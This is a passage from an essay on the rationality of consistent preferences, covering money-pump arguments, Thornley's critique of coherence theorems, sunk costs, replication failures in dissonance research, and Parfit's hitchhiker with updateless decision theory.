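In the three trades above, the academic treats each offer as if it were the last he will ever get. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that he could simply look at the whole series before choosing. Suppose he does, and reasons backwards from the last trade. If he held B, he would pay to exchange it for A. Accepting B at the second trade would then leave him with A and three cents less, and he would rather keep C. So he will refuse the second trade. Knowing this, he accepts the first, pays the dean one cent and keeps C, which he prefers to A.

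Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats this pump, but there are others. Rabinowicz described a more persistent trader, who repeats an offer when the agent refuses it. His argument assumed that the agent would go on trusting his own rationality even after doing something irrational, which is doubtful. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the assumption by making the agent pay at the start. The dean announces three offers in advance:

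1. The academic can pay one cent to keep A, and the dean will go away.
2. If he refuses, he can exchange A for B, and the dean will go away.
3. If he refuses again, he can exchange A for C.

At the third offer he would take C, because he prefers it to A. So at the second offer his real choice is between B and C, and he would take B. At the first offer, his real choice is therefore between B and A less one cent. He prefers A by more than a cent, so he pays. If he had refused all three offers, he would have kept A without paying. Foresight can't protect him here, because he pays as a result of looking ahead. Every choice he would make by this reasoning also ends his dealings with the dean, so we need not assume that he would stay rational after a mistake. With more rounds, the same reasoning can cost him over $1,000,000.

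Gustafsson accepts the objection that paying the cent was sensible, since the academic knew he would otherwise end up with B. But he says that the target of the argument is "the structure of your preferences" rather than the first choice. The only reason the academic can't count on keeping A for free is that he knows he would trade it away.

Another reply is to redescribe the outcomes, as in the Allais case. Perhaps the agent prefers A less one cent to B in general, but not when he could have kept A for free. Unrestricted redescription could make any choices look consistent, so Gustafsson would treat two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to care about the difference. He thinks it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about having been money-pumped. He acknowledges that this is a substantial restriction on what people may prefer, which a purely formal decision theory would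 not impose.

### The cost of refusing every offer

The academic could also plan to refuse all three offers and stick to the plan. This is resolute choice, and it lets him keep A for free. But the plan requires him to turn down C at the end, when only A and C are left and he strictly prefers C. Gustafsson thinks this is irrational, partly for Steele and Stefánsson's reason that an agent's preferences already include any concern for its commitments. He also argues that the plan has lost its purpose by the last offer, because the academic made it to avoid paying for A or ending up with B, and neither can happen at that point.

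He might instead come to prefer A to C once he has made the plan. He could then easily refuse C, but he would have given up one of the three preferences that formed the circle. Someone who has to change his preferences to escape a money pump has conceded the argument against circular preferences.

It is not even clear that resolute choice makes him better off. He prefers A to A less one cent, so he has done better than if he had paid. But he also prefers C to A, and B to C. He thinks every outcome he could reach is worse than some other he could reach. Someone who cares only about results therefore needs a standard other than the academic's preferences to say which strategy wins. Resolute choice may be more useful to agents whose preferences don't form a circle.

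### Preferences with gaps

An agent without circular preferences may still break the axiom of completeness. Elliott Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) gives the example of a choice between a Fabergé egg and one's long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither without being indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose the egg. If the extra dollar doesn't decide it, she has what philosophers call a preferential gap.

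She prefers the egg (A) to the same egg with one dollar less (A-minus), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. She may therefore swap A for B, and then B for A-minus. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but after both she has paid a dollar for an egg she already had. Unlike the academic, she didn't have to complete the circle, because her preferences also allowed her to keep the album.

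Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding an agent to choose any option worse than one she has already turned down. The agent in the example turned down A when she swapped the egg for the album. A-minus is worse than A, so the rule requires her to keep the album. She has no objection, because she doesn't prefer A-minus to the album.

The rule never requires her to act against a preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive and she knows which offers are coming. It forbids an option Y only when she has turned down something better, X. If she likes Z less than Y, she also likes Z less than X, so the rule forbids Z too and can't make her choose it over Y. And with foresight, she would not have turned down X if that left her with only Y and Z.

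The academic can't follow the rule so easily. If he refuses the dean's first two offers, he has turned down B, which he prefers to C. The rule then forbids him to take C at the third offer, so he has to keep A even though he prefers C.

A rule about past choices protects the owner of the egg from the loss, which people had thought only a utility function could do. She has no utility function over the things she might own. She swaps A for B, but on another occasion, starting with the album and having turned nothing down, she might swap it for A-minus. A utility function that fitted both swaps would have to score B at least as high as A, and A-minus at least as high as B. That is impossible, because A scores higher than A-minus.

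Gustafsson has a more elaborate pump for agents with gaps. Suppose that even two dollars would not settle her choice between the egg and the album. A trader makes these offers, and the dealings end as soon as she accepts one:

1. Keep the egg for $1.
2. Keep the egg for $2.
3. Take the album for nothing.
4. Choose between the egg for nothing and the album for $1.

At the last stage she might choose either. If she refused the free album at the third stage, she might therefore end up paying for it, and she couldn't get anything she likes better than the album, so she would accept it there. At the second stage, then, she might either pay $2 for the egg or wait for the album. If she refused the first offer, she might end up paying $2 for the egg instead of $1, and she couldn't get anything she prefers to having the egg for $1. So she pays the dollar as a precaution. She could have kept the egg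 for nothing by refusing the first three offers and choosing it at the end.

Thornley's rule removes both risks, so she can safely turn down the first offer. Once she has refused to keep the egg for $1, she will never pay $2 for it, and once she has refused the album for free, she will never pay for it.

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind because they make a choice depend on options that are no longer available. Once she has refused the free album, he treats the missed chance as a sunk cost and sees nothing irrational in paying for the album. He also argues that she should take the precaution even if she is certain how she would break such ties.

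This is hard to accept if what matters is how well she does. An agent who knows that she will follow the rule would be paying a dollar to insure against something she is not going to do. The usual complaint about sunk costs is that they lead people to choose things they like less, whereas she considers her past choices only when she has no preference between her options. The rule ties her present choices to her past ones, but the only reason to follow it is that it saves her money.

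### Whether there are coherence theorems

According to *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the argument against circular pizza preferences is one of "a large family of coherence theorems". People who appeal to these theorems usually take them to show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless its choices can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Thornley argues that no theorem shows this, and goes through the results people usually cite.

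| Result | What it establishes | Why it is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage and Bolker–Jeffrey theorems | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms fit expected utility | Does not mention losses or dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | Credences that break the laws of probability allow a sure loss | Puts no constraint on preferences |
| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Says nothing about preferences or losses |
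| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some suitable set of probabilities | Assumes complete and transitive preferences |

The case for the four axioms lacks an argument that breaking each one leads to a loss. Gustafsson offers such arguments for completeness, transitivity and independence, but their premises can be disputed, as the disagreement over sunk costs shows. His arguments for transitivity and independence also assume completeness, so they fail as they stand if Thornley's rule defeats the argument for completeness. The argument against strictly circular preferences doesn't depend on completeness, so it still applies to the academic.

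The rule has drawbacks. An agent that follows it has to remember what it has turned down, and the guarantee that it will never have to act against its preferences covers only offers it foresees. Someone who turns down a good flat because she expects to find a better one, and then finds only worse ones, would have to go without a flat to obey the rule, so she would do better to break it. The rule is therefore a good policy for a known series of trades but a poor one for much of ordinary life.

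A defender of the older claim could also make the weaker claim that agents that do well tend to come close to maximizing expected utility, even if nobody can prove that they must. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, discusses an argument of this kind to find out whether expected utility theory can predict how advanced AI systems would behave. He suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds for predicting behaviour, but he does not defend it in detail. His first objection concerns continuity, for which nobody has found a money pump.

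Someone who prefers $2 to $1 but would not risk death for the extra dollar at any odds violates continuity, since no gamble between $2 and death is as good to her as $1. If she held such a gamble, she would pay a cent to remove the risk of death, whether that risk was one in ten or one in a trillion. Gustafsson finds this nearly as bad as being money-pumped. But the cent buys this person a little safety, whereas someone who is money-pumped pays for what she could have had for free.

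Bales also doubts that capable agents would try to remove every inconsistency. Being immune to money pumps helps only if someone is likely to try one, and people mostly exploit each other in other ways, such as by lying or using economic power. Investors with perfectly consistent preferences can still lose their savings to someone who knows more about the stock market, and they might have done better to study the market than to make their preferences consistent. If an agent models the world in enough detail, making all its choices fit expected utility theory also takes more computation than it could manage.

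Company boards are a good example because they face strong competition and many decide by majority vote. Suppose Alice ranks three proposals Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three directors prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. So the board's preferences form a circle, like the academic's. Companies continue to vote this way, presumably because nobody is exploiting the circle or because the advantages of voting outweigh the risk. Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation would push agents some way towards expected utility, mainly in situations they often meet or where exploitation is a serious danger.

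### Utility functions over whole histories

All of this assumes that the agent cares about what it ends up with. But a utility function can also assign numbers to whole histories, and Rohin Shah pointed out in 2018 that any behaviour then maximizes some utility function. For example, the function can assign 1 to histories in which the agent does what it actually does, and 0 to all others.

In an example from Bales, someone pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. She may have most wanted a banana at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. If so, her trades only look like a money pump. The researcher Katja Grace compares such an agent to a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller ends up where she started, but the airline hasn't exploited her,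 because she wanted the time in Paris.

Shah concluded that an agent can fit expected utility theory without pursuing goals in any ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound, but argues that Shah misses an important connection between the axioms and the pursuit of goals. One way to connect them is to let the utility function depend only on the state of the world, such as which contract the academic holds and how much money he has. His three trades are then a waste again. Yudkowsky replied to Shah that something usually does select agents by their later outcomes. Natural selection, for example, works against animals that run around in circles, so most animals behave as if they had ranked desires.

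These answers are reasonable, but they depend on assumptions about which outcomes matter. Without such assumptions, requiring an agent to maximize some utility function rules out no behavior. The academic's trades count as a mistake because we assume he cares about his job and his money, and not about the pleasure of visiting the dean.

### Whether an inconsistent agent has reason to change

Grace has also asked whether an incoherent agent has any reason, by its own standards, to become more coherent. The academic lost three cents, but he considered each of the three exchanges an improvement. If the loss is a reason to change his preferences, the improvements may be an equally good reason to keep them.

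Grace's own example is a person who is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. This person would not mind swapping $2 for an apple and then the apple for $1, or doing the reverse. Repeating such swaps can turn any combination of apples and money into any other, so the person is implicitly indifferent between all of them. The same goes for anything else they would exchange for money. Similarly, in logic, every conclusion follows from a contradiction. If the person's preferences support every evaluation, they support becoming less coherent as much as becoming more coherent. Grace allows that the incoherence might affect only a small area of someone's preferences, and notes that slightly incoherent people do not in fact value everything equally and seem to become more coherent with time.

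Bales describes a case in which an agent would have a reason not to repair its circular preferences. Suppose an agent with the academic's preferences designs a successor and makes it consistent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will sometimes pay to exchange C for A. The original agent prefers C to A, so it would regard this as paying to make things worse.

Becoming consistent need not improve the academic's results by an independent standard, as with the wavering agent in the first section. Suppose that contracts A, B and C are truly worth 1, 2 and 3, and that he chooses between two of them at a time, with each pair coming up equally often. His circular preferences lead him to take each contract a third of the time, for an average value of 2.

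| Preference he reverses | New ranking | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| None | Circular | 2 |
| A over B | B, C, A | 2.33 |
| B over C | C, A, B | 2.33 |
| C over A | A, B, C | 1.33 |

Reversing one preference at random protects him from the dean, but his expected average is still 2. A random reversal leaves the average unchanged whatever the contracts are worth, because the gains and losses from the three possible reversals always cancel out.

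He can do better than pick at random if he trusts some of his preferences more than others. He may well wonder whether $1,000 matters more than two steps in rank, or whether he cares about rank as much as he thought, but he is unlikely to doubt that keeping a job is better than keeping the same job and losing three cents. The three preferences that produced the circle of trades together conflict with that one, so he has a reason to re-examine them. An agent equally sure of all its preferences would have no basis for choosing which ones to re-examine, and Grace's question would remain open for it.

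## Whether past choices count when a project is half finished

Gustafsson treats a chance that an agent has already turned down as a sunk cost, a loss that nothing she does now can recover. Sunk costs are more familiar from projects that go badly. Suppose a woman has spent $6,000 restoring an old sailing boat. The rest of the work will cost $5,000, the finished boat will be worth $4,000 to her, and nobody would buy it as it is. If she finishes, she loses another $1,000. If she stops, she loses nothing more. Counting the $6,000 already spent, she loses $7,000 in total if she finishes and $6,000 if she stops, so the difference is still $1,000. Someone who maximizes value from here on can therefore ignore the $6,000, and should stop.

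Now suppose she carefully inspected the boat before taking it on and judged that it would be worth 70. She remembers the figure but has forgotten what she saw. If she should weight the old and new estimates equally, the expected value is 55, and she can expect to gain 5 by finishing. Her past decision now counts, but only as evidence. It would count just as much if an equally knowledgeable stranger had inspected the boat, or if she had spent 6 on it instead of 60.

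Finishing is worthwhile as long as the old estimate deserves more than a third of the weight. Equal weight may be too much for it. If today's estimate of 40 already reflects what she saw at the inspection, averaging the two counts that evidence twice. She also misjudged the cost. A boat worth 70 is only worth restoring for less than 70, and this one will have cost 110. Having been so wrong about the cost, she may have been wrong about the value too.

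### Reasons for carrying on

Lost evidence is one of several reasons for honouring a past choice. We can test whether a reason supports consistency itself by keeping the past choice fixed and changing something else. If the reason then disappears, it did not come from the past choice alone.

| Reason to finish the boat | What would remove it |
|---|---|
| She has forgotten the evidence behind her decision | She finds her old notes |
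| Thinking it through again is costly | A reliable review is free |
| Other people rely on her decision | They release her |
| Plans are useless unless people mostly keep them | She can change this plan without disturbing anything else |
| Finishing would give her past effort a meaning | The finished boat would not make the effort worthwhile |

Reconsidering a project can cost more than it is worth, so carrying on can be justified even when it might be a mistake. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of gaining 5 by finishing and a 20% chance of losing 10. Finishing without further thought is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. For a fee of 3, a surveyor could tell her whether finishing would bring a gain or a loss, and she would finish only if it were a gain. Hiring the surveyor is worth 0.8 × 5 − 3 = 1 on average, so she does better to finish without asking. If the fee were 1, hiring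 the surveyor would be worth 3, and she should do it.

Other people's reliance on the project also matters because it affects the results. If a friend has booked a holiday on the boat and she would owe him 15 for cancelling, she should finish, because finishing loses her only 10. She may also think she owes it to him to keep her word, whatever the cost. But the friend can release her from her promise, which would not be possible if her reason for finishing were simply that she had chosen to restore the boat.

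The argument from planning comes from Michael Bratman. As Antti Kauppinen explains in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self*, Bratman thinks that intentions let people coordinate what they do at different times, because an intention rules out options that clash with it. Once the boat's owner has decided to restore it, she can rent a mooring for June and turn down a share in someone else's boat. She couldn't do this if she reopened the question every morning. Like the argument about saving for retirement in the first section, this argument appeals to results.

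Planning may still give past choices a little weight of their own. Kauppinen argues that if two goals are equally worthwhile, the one a person already has takes priority by default, though he admits that philosophers have found it hard to explain why. The man in the first section who could swap his choir for a chess club would have some reason to stay in the choir. But this priority lasts only until he reconsiders, and he has already begun reconsidering if he is asking himself whether to switch.

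### Giving past effort a meaning

Kauppinen agrees with economists that it is irrational to honour costs that really are sunk. In his example, someone has paid $120 to see one band and then gets a free ticket to see a band she likes better on the same night. She should go to the second concert, but consistency doesn't require it. She could like the second band better and still consistently prefer to see the first, because otherwise her $120 ticket would be wasted. To criticize her, we have to say that using the ticket does her no good. The sunk cost fallacy is therefore a mistake about value, which perfectly consistent people can make.

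Kauppinen counts a past investment as sunk only if nothing the person can still do would make a noteworthy difference to its value for her. He thinks some past investments are not sunk in this sense, because what people do now can affect whether their earlier efforts led to anything. Similarly, nobody in 1618 could have known that the Thirty Years War had begun, because that depended on what happened later. For example, Jerry, a lawyer who has recovered from addiction, can work either with immigrants or with young people who have drug problems. He would be equally happy and do equally good work in both jobs. Kauppinen thinks Jerry has a reason to choose the second, because his worst years would then have taught him something he could use.

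Kauppinen's explanation is that a life goes better when a person's actions contribute to worthwhile aims, and that success is worth more to someone who has earned it by effort and skill. If finishing the boat would make years of carpentry worth an extra 12 to its owner, the owner gains 2 by finishing.

This is still a reason about results, although some of the results concern the past. It doesn't require people to continue what they were doing, since Jerry's job has nothing in common with his old aim of getting drunk. Kauppinen also imagines an engineer who is close to a breakthrough in solar cells when a cult converts him to a new aim, filling a lake with trash. Kauppinen thinks it would be better for the engineer to finish the solar cells, because they were worth making.

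Dale Dorsey comes closer to defending consistency itself. He argues that someone who starts knitting a sweater expects her future self to respect the effort and finish it, so she can't fairly ignore her past self's projects. Kauppinen replies that if these selves are separate, she owes her past self nothing, at least as a matter of prudence, and if they are one person, it needs no special explanation that she should care how her own efforts turn out.

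In practice, almost anyone who can't bear to stop can say that finishing will give the effort a meaning. Kauppinen's definition requires the gain to be real, whatever the person prefers, but it gives no way to measure it. In the boat example, the right choice depends on whether the gain is more than 10.

### Wanting to be steady

Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, argues that the central requirements of decision theory can be justified only to agents who want their dispositions to choose to be stable. Decision theorists usually defend these requirements as part of instrumental rationality, which means choosing good means to one's ends. Thoma thinks this defence switches between two standards of success. If we judge an agent by her preferences between whole outcomes, it is obvious why she should choose what she prefers, but the argument against circular preferences fails. If we judge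 her by more basic desires, such as wanting money or a nice view, a money pump is clearly bad for her because it wastes money. But her preferences are then only a summary of her desires, and several summaries may be equally good.

In one of Thoma's examples, a renter compares three apartments. C is the largest and A the smallest. B has the best view and C the worst. A has the shortest commute and B the longest. She prefers whichever apartment is better on at least two of these three features, so she prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. She can therefore choose B over A, swap B for C, and then pay $25 to swap C for A, which she could have chosen at the start without paying the $25.

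She could avoid this by adopting a consistent ranking, but only if she keeps it. Suppose she ranks C first and A last for the first two choices, but before the final offer she comes to rank A first and values it at over $25 more than the others. Her desires might support both rankings equally well. Her preferences are consistent each time she chooses, but she still pays the $25.

She could also keep her circular preferences but refuse the last swap this once. Thornley's rule about options turned down would have the same effect here. So she can escape the money pump either by having stable, consistent preferences or by having circular ones that change at the right moment. Like Thornley's rule, the second method depends on memory and foresight. But stability can be needlessly restrictive. Thoma discusses a person attached to a device with many settings. Each setting brings more money than the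 last and slightly more pain, but the increase in pain is always too small for her to feel. If she adopts a fixed preference for stopping at setting 300, she must also refuse a single offer to move to 301 on some later day, when there is no danger that she will go further.

A desire for stable dispositions would be enough to justify consistent preferences. Thoma can justify the rule that an agent should choose what she most prefers from a longer list only if the agent also wants her choice to stay the same when options she won't take are added. Thoma gives a parallel argument for choices under uncertainty. She finds such desires common and reasonable, but instrumental rationality can't require them because it places no requirements on what people want.

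Thoma's argument doesn't threaten the defect view, which doesn't treat consistency as a means to anything, but it is a serious problem for anyone who says that all agents must be consistent because consistency leads to better results. They can reply that Thoma sets aside forgetting and surprise offers, which give most people a reason to be fairly steady even if they don't care about steadiness for its own sake. But that reason is stronger in some situations than in others, so it supports a habit of steadiness rather than a requirement.

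### Why erratic change looks irrational

Suppose someone pays a nickel to swap her banana for an apple, then another nickel to swap back. She seems to have acted foolishly, even though each swap may have been what she wanted at the time. In *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, Doody (2019) asks why she looks irrational if, as time-slice rationality holds, no requirement of rationality applies across time.

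Doody compares two game shows. On the first, a contestant knows that box A holds a skiing holiday and box B a beach holiday. She puts a $50 voucher in one box and then chooses which box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in B. Moments later she decides that skiing would be more fun and takes A, without the voucher. On the second show, everyone knows there is a five in six chance that B holds a ranch holiday and A a cruise; otherwise the prizes are swapped. The contestant prefers the ranch and puts the voucher in B. The host then reveals that the ranch holiday is in A, so she takes A.

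Both contestants would have been $50 better off if they had put the voucher in A. Both acted sensibly at each step, provided the first thought her preference had at least an even chance of lasting. But the first seems irrational and the second merely unlucky.

According to Doody, the difference is that the first contestant could have hidden her mistake by taking the beach holiday, which would have made it look as though everything had gone to plan. The second contestant couldn't, because the audience knew the odds and could see where the prizes were. Doody thinks that people want to be able to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves because nobody wants a partner who is unpredictable or makes bad bets. Over time they have come to want this for its own sake, much as people enjoy artificial sweeteners even though a sweet tooth was useful because sugar has calories. So when the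 first contestant passed up the holiday, she acted against something she wanted at the time, and this mistake needn't involve any rule about the past.

This also explains why only some sunk costs tempt us. A man rents a suit to impress his idol at a party, then learns that she isn't coming. He may wear it anyway, since people wear suits to parties and nobody has to know that he wasted his money. But a camper who has rented an expensive raincoat feels no urge to wear it in the sunshine, because that wouldn't hide the waste. The desire Doody describes differs from the one Thoma needs, because a contestant who takes the beach holiday to save face still prefers skiing and has only made herself look steady.

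People are more forgiving of someone who abandons a plan when the stakes are high. Doody takes a case from Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a young man leaves his sick mother to fight the Nazis, finishes his training and then goes home to look after her. He would have done better never to leave, but few people would call him irrational. Doody points out that the young man's choice matters far more than one about a holiday, that months have passed, and that the decision may change what kind of person he is.

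An alien who doesn't care what anyone thinks of it is a harder case for Doody, because it would seem just as irrational if it played the first game and changed its mind. Doody answers that our intuitions developed for judging other people and may be unreliable about aliens. This is possible, but Sarah Moss, whom Doody cites, suggests an explanation that doesn't require our intuitions to be unreliable. When people change their minds quickly, repeatedly or without reflection, this may be evidence that they haven't really changed their minds. On this account, which applies the symptom view to choices over time, the contestant's switch looks bad because it suggests that one of her two choices was careless, and the same would be true of the alien.

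### The pull of past statements

People may also stick to what they have said and done without having any reason to. Isenberg and Brauer (2022) define consistency, as behavioural researchers use the word, as complying with one's own beliefs, actions, statements and self-image. In the LessWrong essay *Cached Selves*, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk argue that this can happen by accident. Someone who makes a casual remark to please her friends may later take it as a sign of what she believes. They rely mainly on three experiments:

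- **The dull task.** In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a tedious experiment was interesting. Those who got $20 went on thinking it was boring, but those who got $1 were liable to say later that it had been interesting.
- **The forbidden robot.** Jonathan Freedman told boys aged seven to nine not to play with a toy robot. Later another researcher gave them permission. Most of the boys who had heard severe threats, or whom Freedman had supervised, now played with it. Most of those who had heard only a mild threat did not.
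- **The ugly sign.** Freedman and Scott Fraser asked homeowners to put a large "Drive Safely" sign in their yards. Only 19% agreed, compared with 76% of those whom a volunteer had asked two weeks earlier to display a tiny one. Among people who had been asked to sign a petition about keeping America beautiful, it was nearly half.

One explanation of the first result is cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding attitudes that conflict with each other or with one's behaviour. On this account, people who lied for $1 had no good excuse, so they changed their opinion to match what they had said. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with 4,898 participants in 39 laboratories. The researchers used a later version of the experiment, in which people write in favour of a policy they oppose,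 such as higher tuition fees. They reminded one group that they were free to refuse, simply told a second group to write, and had a third group write about something neutral. If the theory is right, the first group should change their minds more than the second, because they can't say that anyone made them write.

Support for the policy rose about as much among those who felt free to refuse (1.00 point) as among those under instruction (0.97), and by 0.47 among those given the neutral topic. After the essay, the first two groups differed by 0.03 standard deviations, which was opposite to the predicted direction and indistinguishable from zero. The 1983 study it was modelled on had only 30 participants and found a difference of 2.40.

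Writing the essay did have a small effect, 0.26 standard deviations compared with the neutral topic. But those who felt most uncomfortable about writing it ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to explain if participants changed their minds to relieve discomfort. They may have changed their minds mainly because they found some of their own arguments convincing, rather than because they wanted to be consistent.

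Since the replication used essays and free choice, it leaves open whether the original $1 and $20 result would hold up. There are also wider grounds for doubt. Sleegers and colleagues (2024) find in *When Replication Fails* that dissonance studies have often used too few people. *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* reviews evidence from outside the laboratory that hazing does not make fraternities more united and that cults tend not to survive a failed prophecy, although the theory predicts that people will come to value whatever they have suffered for.

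The sign experiment has fared little better. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* describes direct replications in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the small request made people more likely to agree to the large one in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 it had no significant effect in either country. Other studies have found an effect, but never one as large as Freedman and Fraser's. *Cached Selves* also repeats the claim that nearly everyone agreed to the small request, but according to a correction by the textbook publisher Macmillan Learning, the original paper doesn't report how many did. For the robot experiment, Salamon and Rayhawk mention a similar result with pre-schoolers, which is encouraging but not a direct replication.

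A note added to *Cached Selves* in 2021 accepts that most studies of priming, a related effect the essay discusses, have probably failed to replicate, but says the essay's advice still seems useful in practice. Some of that advice, such as avoiding petitions, makes little sense if the effects are weak. But Salamon and Rayhawk also suggest taking an equal's opinion as seriously as one's own opinion from ten minutes ago, which doesn't depend on the experiments. If two equally sensible friends often argue and usually end up where they began, each is probably giving her own earlier view more weight than it deserves as evidence.

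## The hitchhiker who must pay after the rescue

The owner of the boat had reason to finish it only if finishing would still do some good. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a problem from decision theory, carrying out a plan does no good when the time comes, but the agent benefits greatly beforehand from being someone who would carry it out. A traveller has broken down in the desert and will die there unless a passing driver takes him to town. He has no cash, but he could withdraw $1,000 in town and give it to her. She can't make him pay once they arrive, so she takes him only if she predicts that he will, and she is very good at telling when people are lying.

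Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a milder version, in which the traveller risks only a night in the desert. This traveller can't lie convincingly and never does what he believes will be worse for him. He knows that he wouldn't pay after getting home, and the driver can see it in his face. He can't simply decide to keep his promise, because he can't decide to do something he knows he won't do. In Yudkowsky's version, which the Alignment Forum's *Parfit's Hitchhiker* quotes, the traveller's life is at stake and both people are perfectly selfish. Most people would pay out of gratitude or honesty, so assuming selfishness leaves only the question of whether paying serves the traveller's own ends.

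### Better off in the desert, worse off in town

Suppose the rescue is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and the driver predicts correctly with probability p. A traveller who would pay gets a lift with probability p and ends up with $999,000, so he expects 999,000p. One who would refuse gets a lift only if the driver is wrong, so he expects 1,000,000(1 − p). The two are equal when 1,999,000p = 1,000,000, so payers do better once p exceeds about 0.5003. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets p at 0.99, so a payer expects $989,010 and a refuser $10,000.

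The driver doesn't need to be nearly that good. If she took 51% of payers and 50% of refusers, payers would still expect $509,490, compared with $500,000 for refusers. An encyclopedia-style entry, also called *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, makes the same point about a driver who is only fairly good at reading faces.

Once the traveller is in town, he is safe whether or not he pays. Paying leaves him with $999,000 and refusing leaves him with $1,000,000. If 1,000 payers and 1,000 refusers each meet a driver who predicts with 99% accuracy, about 990 payers and 10 refusers reach town. The refusers are $1,000 better off among the people in town, but the payers are far ahead when all 2,000 are compared. Both comparisons are correct, and the dispute is over which one should guide a traveller who has already arrived.

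The notes on *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* define a plan as rationally choosable if it would be rational to pick it from all the possible plans, and as rationally implementable if it would be rational at each step to do what the plan prescribes. Dynamic consistency requires the same plans to pass both tests. In the desert, the traveller would choose the plan of riding to town and paying. But once he gets there, he should not pay according to either causal decision theory or its main rival, evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the news of it would be. He already knows he is safe, so the news that he had paid would only mean he was $1,000 poorer.

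### Gauthier and McClennen on carrying out the plan

David Gauthier thinks the traveller should pay. In *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice*, McClennen (2009) summarizes Gauthier's view that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximizing one's own utility. Gauthier argues that people can partly tell what others are disposed to do. Someone who breaks promises whenever it benefits him will be left out of useful agreements, so he would do better to be trustworthy. Gauthier therefore judges dispositions by their results, and counts an act as rational if it comes from a disposition that is good to have.

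Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, shows how much depends on when the disposition has to be good. There are three versions of the view:

- **Expected benefit.** It is rational to act on a disposition if one had good reason, when acquiring it, to think that it would make one's life go better.
- **Benefit overall.** One must also still have reason to think that acquiring it did make one's life go better.
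- **Present benefit.** One must have reason to think that having the disposition is making one's life go better now.

Gauthier first held that it is rational to act on a disposition if acquiring it was expected to benefit the agent. Parfit replied with a story about two people on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb unless the other obeys. The victim makes himself disposed to ignore all threats, which should stop the other man from making them. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. On Gauthier's first view, it is rational for the victim to keep the coconut and die.

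Gauthier revised his view to require that a disposition benefit the agent overall, since the victim's disposition to ignore threats has now turned out badly. But Parfit adds that ignoring threats had once saved the victim's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. The disposition has still done him more good than harm, so on the revised view he should keep the coconut and die just before he would have been free. Requiring present benefit instead avoids this result, but then the hitchhiker no longer has a reason to pay. His trustworthiness got him rescued from the desert, but once he is in town it only costs him $1,000.

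In the 1990s Gauthier narrowed the view again, so that it supported keeping assurances but not carrying out failed threats. The narrower view supports paying in the traveller's case, because even after paying he is $999,000 better off than if he had been unable to give the assurance. Someone who carries out a failed threat is usually worse off than if she had never made it. Still, it is hard to see why a benefit that a selfish man has already received and can't lose should give him a reason to pay.

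Parfit himself holds that it would be rational for the traveller to make himself trustworthy but irrational for him to act on that trustworthiness by paying. He compares the traveller to a man who takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, so that a robber's threats won't work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but burning his manuscripts under its influence because he wants to preserve them is not. Parfit also denies that self-interest fails as an aim by its own standard. Under the self-interest theory, the traveller should become trustworthy if he can. If he could have changed and didn't, he can't blame the theory for his night in the desert, just as a patient who ignores his doctor's advice can't blame the doctor.

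A defender of Gauthier may say that the traveller should believe that paying is rational, because otherwise he can't become a payer. Shelly Kagan, whom Parfit cites, objects that Gauthier's theory conflicts with the ordinary theory of self-interest, and so is false if the ordinary theory is true. If the ordinary theory is false, it doesn't matter that it implies we should believe Gauthier's.

Edward McClennen's defence of resolute choice tries to justify the plan to the traveller both in the desert and in town. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he argues that coordinating one's choices over time saves resources that one values both when planning and when acting. Suppose the traveller could radio a lawyer and arrange a $5,000 contract that would force him to pay. A sophisticated traveller, who predicts his own refusal, would buy the contract and spend $6,000 in total. A resolute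 traveller would spend $1,000, and he would still value the $5,000 he saved once he reached town.

This is a good reason to want to be resolute, and it doesn't require a drug or a false belief. But the traveller already has the whole saving when he reaches town, and he would keep it even if he then refused to pay. McClennen's argument requires him to choose between whole plans at that point, and a critic will say that he can now choose only whether to pay.

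### Choosing before the facts are known

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, gives a principled reason to choose between whole plans. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains it in terms of policies, which specify what to do for each thing the agent might observe. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it observed anything. In the hitchhiker problem, the policy of paying on arrival is worth $989,010 and the policy of refusing is worth $10,000, so the agent pays. The paper argues that agents who choose policies can't do worse than agents who respond to each new fact, because responding to each new fact is itself one of the available policies.

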